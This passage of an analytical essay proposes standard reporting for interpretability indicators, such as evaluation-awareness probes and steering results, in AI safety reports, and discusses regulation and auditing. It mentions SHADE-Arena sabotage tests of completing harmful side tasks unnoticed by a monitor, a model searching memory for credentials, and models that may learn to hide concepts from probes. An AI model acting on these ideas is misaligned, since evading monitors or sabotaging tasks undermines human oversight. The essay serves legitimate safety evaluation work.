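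The steering strength alone could account for the difference. Relative to the average activation norm in the middle layer, it was 0.1 for Mythos Preview and 0.01 for Mythos 5. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview roughly as strongly as it could without damaging the output, but chose a strength for Mythos 5 at which the damage was negligible. One of the three directions was also different. The Mythos 5 tests used 200 scenarios that Anthropic selected partly because they often led the model to mention being tested.

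Anthropic also steered Mythos 5 with five control directions taken from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Some of these controls changed the rate of misaligned behaviour about as much as the most effective awareness direction did. The awareness direction also reduced spoken awareness, which the controls did not do consistently, and this is stronger evidence than the change in behaviour.

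A higher reading doesn't always predict more of the related behaviour, either. Anthropic studied a feature for unsafe and risky code in an early version of Mythos Preview, using a transcript in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Both weakening and strengthening the feature reduced the search, in the first case because the model no longer considered it and in the second because the model recognised it as unsafe and refused. Higher activity in the next model could therefore mean that the model is more inclined to act unsafely or more likely to refuse.

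Anthropic found the same kind of instability over time within one model. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the researchers could seldom explain a change in behaviour by a feature becoming more or less active. This instability is likely to be worse between separately trained models.

### Comparisons that already work

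The model welfare chapter of the Mythos Preview card also contains a better comparison between models. Anthropic wrote 450 questions about a model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. For Mythos Preview and several earlier models, Anthropic read emotion probes on the token just before each answer, subtracted the readings for simple factual questions, and compared the result with readings on messages from distressed users.

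Most earlier models had similar emotion readings for prompts from distressed users and for questions about themselves. Mythos Preview had clearly higher sadness readings for the distressed users. It could have been representing users' distress more negatively, so the researchers added a set of demanding tasks as another reference point. Its joy readings for questions about itself were almost as high as for those tasks, whereas in the other models they were notably lower. This suggests that what changed was mainly how it represented its own circumstances.

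The comparison works because it contrasts prompts within each model, and whether the sadness reading is higher on one kind of prompt than on another doesn't depend on the probe's units. The size of the gap is still hard to compare between models, and the probe readings are only weakly linked to behaviour. They correlated at only 0.18 to 0.46 with a judge's ratings of the emotion in Mythos Preview's answers. Anthropic also warns that the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, so they don't directly measure the model's own state.

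Anthropic already retests earlier models when it changes the method of a behavioural test. SHADE-Arena, for example, tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic introduced a stronger monitor and searched for better prompts, then ran every model in the comparison with every prompt. Earlier, in June, it allowed models to reason at length in another sabotage test and ran all of them under the new condition.

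The same practice would fix much of the record on internal indicators. Repeating a probe measurement usually takes little work: running the older model on the prompts and rebuilding the direction. Repeating an NLA measurement takes more work because each model needs an NLA that can read its activations. The comparison is also less certain, since a newer NLA may mention tests more often simply because it describes activations better.

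### What the rules ask for

Anthropic's compliance framework describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. Anthropic says the framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, outside evaluators test versions of a model before release, and Anthropic uses their findings in its risk assessment and launch decision.

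Other American states are adding duties. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law will take effect in January 2027 and require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 already requires published frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

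Publishing a framework doesn't make internal readings comparable, because a developer could follow its framework exactly and still change its probes with every release. Each report would be accurate on its own. Audits are a more promising way to get comparable readings. If a developer cites internal readings as evidence that a model is safe, an auditor has good reason to ask how it obtained them and what the previous model would score with the current method.

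### A reporting template

The table lists ten items that would let a reader judge whether an internal indicator has changed. The last column gives an invented report on evaluation awareness in an older model M and a newer model N, with AUROC as the score.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and snapshot | Every model measured, and whether the snapshot is the released one | M and N, both as released |
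| Indicator definition | The exact contrast, the tokens read and the formula for combining readings | Ten descriptions of a test against ten of ordinary use; mean reading over the prompt's tokens |
| Data | The number, source and format of the texts, who wrote them, and the unit of counting | 1,000 tests and 1,000 real requests in the same formats; one score per text |
| Layer rule | How and on which data researchers chose the layer | Best layer on 400 separate texts; scores for all layers published |
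| Dictionary settings and seeds | Type, size, sparsity, training data and seeds of any SAE or crosscoder | None used |
| Null baseline | The score of the same procedure with shuffled labels | 0.54 in M, 0.55 in N |
| Behavioural anchor | A behaviour measured identically in each model, and an intervention with controls | When asked, M recognises 61% of texts correctly and N 63%; steering beats the controls in both |
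| Earlier model | A new measurement of at least one earlier model with the current method | M scores 0.71 now; its original report gave 0.78 |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each score and for the difference | M: 0.69 to 0.73; N: 0.73 (0.71 to 0.75); difference: 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Influence on training | Whether scores served as a training signal or led staff to change the training | No direct use; staff repaired two environments that the probe had flagged |

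When the same method is used for both models, the score rises slightly from M to N, but the rise is small enough to be due to chance. Without the new measurement of M, a reader would compare N's 0.73 with the published 0.78 and report a decline.

A team that uses an NLA should also report how it trained the NLA, how accurately the original activations can be reconstructed from the descriptions, and which model judges the descriptions and with what instructions. Changing the judge can alter a rate as easily as a change in the model being studied.

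One re-measured model may not be enough to connect a new method to an old series. In the example, the new method lowers M's score by 0.07. The developer could subtract 0.07 from all its older figures, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. But if an older model L scored 0.74 with the old method and 0.70 with the new one, the difference would be only 0.04, and no single correction would fit both models. The developer would then have to re-measure the whole series or start a new one.

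The item on training needs to cover repairs prompted by an indicator as well as direct training on its scores. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of Mythos 5's post-training. It says that it sometimes fixed problems the probes revealed but never used their scores as a direct training signal. Direct training would favor changes that hide problems from the probe. But even if staff only fix the problems a probe detects, the remaining ones are disproportionately those it misses, so the next model's score overstates its improvement.

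The way a team sets its flagging threshold can also hide a change. In April, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a calibration set. This is a sensible way to choose transcripts for people to read. But if a team draws a new calibration set from each model, about 1% of typical transcripts will exceed the threshold even if the concept becomes much more active overall. To follow a trend, the team needs to report the activation values as well as the number of flags.

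### Objections and replies

Developers can report most items in the template without exposing trade secrets. They might object to a full description of layers and dictionaries because it could reveal a model's width, depth or training data. But they can give relative depth instead of the layer number, and a shuffled-label baseline gives readers much of what they would need the width for. Anthropic has already reported that an SAE is about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview, and has printed both sentences behind one of its evaluation-awareness directions.

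Developers could give the remaining details to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor could rerun the code on both models, check that the older one receives the reported score, and publish only the result. The main drawback is that nobody else could check the work. Noël found the apparent mix-up of layers and test items in published evaluation-awareness scores only because the researchers had released their files, and an auditor might have missed it. Auditor-only access is therefore best kept for information that would help a competitor or an attacker.

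A more serious worry is that a published indicator becomes a target. A developer under pressure to show improvement could train its model to score well, or pick the best-scoring of several snapshots. Even without such intent, the published prompts could end up in later models' training data. Drake and Eberstadt's experiment shows that training against an internal indicator can backfire, since steering a model away from a misalignment direction during training made its later behaviour worse.

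The best protection is to publish the definition and some of the prompts while an auditor keeps an equivalent set private. If an indicator falls from 0.75 to 0.60 between two models on the public prompts but stays at 0.75 on the private ones, the developer has probably changed little beyond the model's response to the published prompts. This check can fail if training suppresses the whole direction, because both scores would fall together. The behavioural anchor and a probe built from different contrasts offer some protection against that, but both could miss a model that has learned to hide the concept.

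Reporting requirements could also commit developers to methods that are still immature, and the system cards support this objection. If regulators had required readings from SAE features in April, Anthropic's official figure for grader awareness would have been close to zero, even though a newer tool found it in many transcripts. The field's priorities are also still changing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team is shifting from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are already the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

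These are good reasons not to prescribe a tool or a passing score, but weaker reasons against a common form of reporting, because frequent changes in method make results hard to compare over time. A rule could let developers replace any tool if they run both the old and new tools on at least one model and publish both results. It could also require them to report measures that disagree. If Anthropic had published only the probe results for Mythos 5, readers would have missed many scenarios that the NLA could distinguish from real use.

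Such a rule might still discourage research. A developer that must document every internal reading may take fewer of them, and the developers that publish the most would attract the most criticism. To limit this, the template could apply only to readings that a developer uses as evidence in a safety decision or presents as a change between models. Exploratory case studies, such as most of those in the Mythos 5.1 card, would remain exempt because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, even without confidence intervals.

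Two developers may also use the same name for different measurements. To address this, each developer would apply its method to the same few open-weight reference models and publish the results. Suppose developer 1 reports an evaluation-awareness score of 0.70 for its own model, and developer 2 reports 0.80 for its own. If their methods also give 0.70 and 0.80 for the same reference model, the gap between the two closed models may come entirely from the methods. Anyone could check the reference scores without access to a closed model.

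The reference models would need to vary in size and architecture, because two methods that agree on an 8-billion-parameter model may disagree on a much larger one. They would also need replacing over time, because an open model from 2026 may lack the concept that developers want to measure in 2028, and because developers could tune their methods until the reference scores agree. Replacing one model at a time would link scores from different years, since each new model would be used alongside several old ones. Reference scores can show that two methods disagree without showing which one is right about a closed model.
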